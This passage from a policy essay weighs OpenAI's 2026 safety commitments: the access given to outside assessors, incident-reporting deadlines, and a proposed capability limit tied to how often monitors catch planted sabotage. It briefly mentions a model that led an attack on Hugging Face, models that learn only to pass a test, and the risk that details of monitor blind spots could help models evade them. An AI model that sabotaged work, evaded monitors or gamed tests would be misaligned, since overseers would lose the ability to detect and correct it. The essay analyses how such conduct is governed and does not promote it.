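These claims are much better than any in the doctrine. A single clear case of attempted subversion inside OpenAI would refute the third. METR's assessment could provide some of the missing information about detection, because METR will look in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

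*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* allows Transluce's assessors to publish, within limits. The team has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, and takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce will say what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

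Transluce's agreement also forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, it could tell the board committee but not the public. OpenAI may not remove Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

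OpenAI presented this programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" means AI in the Accord, and that the six companies signed it voluntarily. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

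OpenAI's commitment to have an auditor by New Year's Day can fail, because people will be able to see whether it has one. But meeting the deadline only requires hiring someone, which a company can do whatever state its safeguards are in. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards are due. How useful the auditors are will depend on whether those standards contain thresholds and whether the auditors can publish their findings.

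The law sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, apply to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
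| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

All three deadlines start only once the developer knows of an incident, so the rules limit how long it can take to report an incident but not how long it can take to notice one. The EU code comes closest to measuring a correction, because it calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

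A deadline also has no effect if the event falls outside the definition of an incident, as the Hugging Face attack did, according to the California official. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June was $6.7 billion, which comes to about $1 million every 20 minutes. Bad publicity would probably deter OpenAI more than the fine.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

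Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closest to a commitment about the whole course of AI development. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, commented that OpenAI had found a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

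His verdict on the second principle is too harsh. If an independent body decided whether safeguards were sufficient, a developer could fail to convince it and would then have to stop. But as Constantin noted, the proposal does not specify a first limit, an enforcer or a consequence. It suggests only one of the six parts of a commitment, a quantity (perplexity), and OpenAI has at least published its own scores.

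As for the first principle, Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. That is reasonable, but a limit that a developer can move whenever it feels ready isn't much of a limit. A rule for moving it would solve this. Since OpenAI wants to tie the first threshold to monitoring, the rule might look like this, again with invented numbers:

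| Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | Lowest perplexity a developer may reach |
|---|---|
| Under 90% | 0.76 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.73 |
| Over 99% | 0.70 |

The limit is a minimum because lower scores mean stronger models. It would change over time, as OpenAI wants, but a developer could loosen it only by improving its monitors, and it would tighten if monitoring became less effective. Since monitoring is getting harder, such a rule might start to constrain developers soon.

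Perplexity would be a weak basis for such a limit because it misses whatever a model gains after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training and from models that reason step by step. If perplexity had been capped at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have built almost everything it released up to late 2025. A developer that reached the limit would shift its computing power to the later stages of training.

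The numbers are also hard to check. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code. Private code makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers, but other laboratories can't repeat the test. OpenAI concedes that it had little data the models hadn't been trained on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of its graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

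He still thinks every laboratory should publish its scores, because the trend within one family of models is informative even if nobody can compare scores across companies at first. He quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but considered it much better than computing power alone, since much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. That seems right, though perplexity would work best as one of several limits, alongside tests of dangerous abilities that also capture the effects of later training.

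OpenAI could make a conditional commitment of its own, even if it replied that no single company should set limits for everyone. That reply would fit the proposal, which says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI might promise not to train below 0.70 until monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage, provided that named rivals make the same promise by a given date. It would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and if they agreed, everyone would know whether OpenAI had kept its word.

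### Would measuring do more harm than good?

People have good reasons to dislike targets. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it. A developer judged on how quickly it fixes serious faults might classify fewer faults as serious, or stop looking for hard-to-find ones. A model trained until it passes a particular test may learn little beyond that test.

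The best defence against cheating is to pair measures that are hard to cheat on at the same time. A developer can lower its incident count by searching less, but then it will catch fewer of the violations planted to test it. It can do well on both measures only by doing roughly what they are meant to encourage. Outside assessors can also keep some of their tests secret and change them between releases. Developers could still cheat, but vague promises are even easier to satisfy without doing the work.

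The first thresholds will be wrong. Clymer and colleagues call their one-month deadline an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer expects to need. They could still build the rest of their argument on it, and anyone who learns that corrections take three months can change that number and see what follows. In the meantime, a threshold that is too strict delays useful products, and one that is too loose reassures people who should be worried. A developer could reduce this harm with a trial period, for instance the first two quarters, in which missing a threshold leads only to publication and the other consequences don't yet apply.

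Fixed rules need not stop OpenAI from learning, which is supposed to be the point of iterative deployment. In the second part of *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, OpenAI urges governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. It wants policy to develop "openly and repeatedly". A company can treat its own thresholds the same way. OpenAI has some experience of this, having written its Critical threshold for cybersecurity well before any model reached it and imposed stronger safeguards when Astra did. Thresholds also make learning easier, because a developer that expected to fix faults in 14 days and needed 40 has learned something about its own methods.

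Disclosure can help rivals, and sometimes attackers. A detailed account of which violations a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it, and might end up in the training data of the models the monitor is supposed to catch. But most of what outsiders need is less sensitive. An auditor can see the details and publish only the share of violations the monitor caught. A developer that wants to keep a forecast secret until launch can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code, but once the developer releases the document, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed.

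OpenAI has already accepted that some of what it publishes will help competitors. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published its perplexity scores, which he considers a central measure of its progress, because he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify helping competitors. If OpenAI can publish those scores, it can probably also publish how many days it takes to fix a fault.

### Changing a commitment in public

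Developers will sometimes need to change commitments like these. A dated, public revision gives the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the day it takes effect. The new wording applies only to events after that day. If a developer promises to fix serious faults within 14 days, takes 20 and then raises the limit to 30, it has still failed to meet the original commitment. Readers can then see whether experience justified the change, and whether recent changes have all made the commitments easier to keep.

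A developer makes a silent revision when it announces a new commitment without acknowledging the old one. OpenAI's programme for outside assessors looks like an example. On 12 September Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-level" access. Two months later the company announced its four assessors, and Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had set up the programme voluntarily and with credible partners, but he noticed that OpenAI cited the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

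Starting with six weeks of limited access is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong when outsiders work beside secret research, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI may still intend to keep the original promise. But in April Altman had said the company would be open about changes to its operating principles, and two sentences would have been enough here, one saying that OpenAI had promised employee-level access in September and was starting with something narrower, and one giving the date by which it expected to provide the rest.
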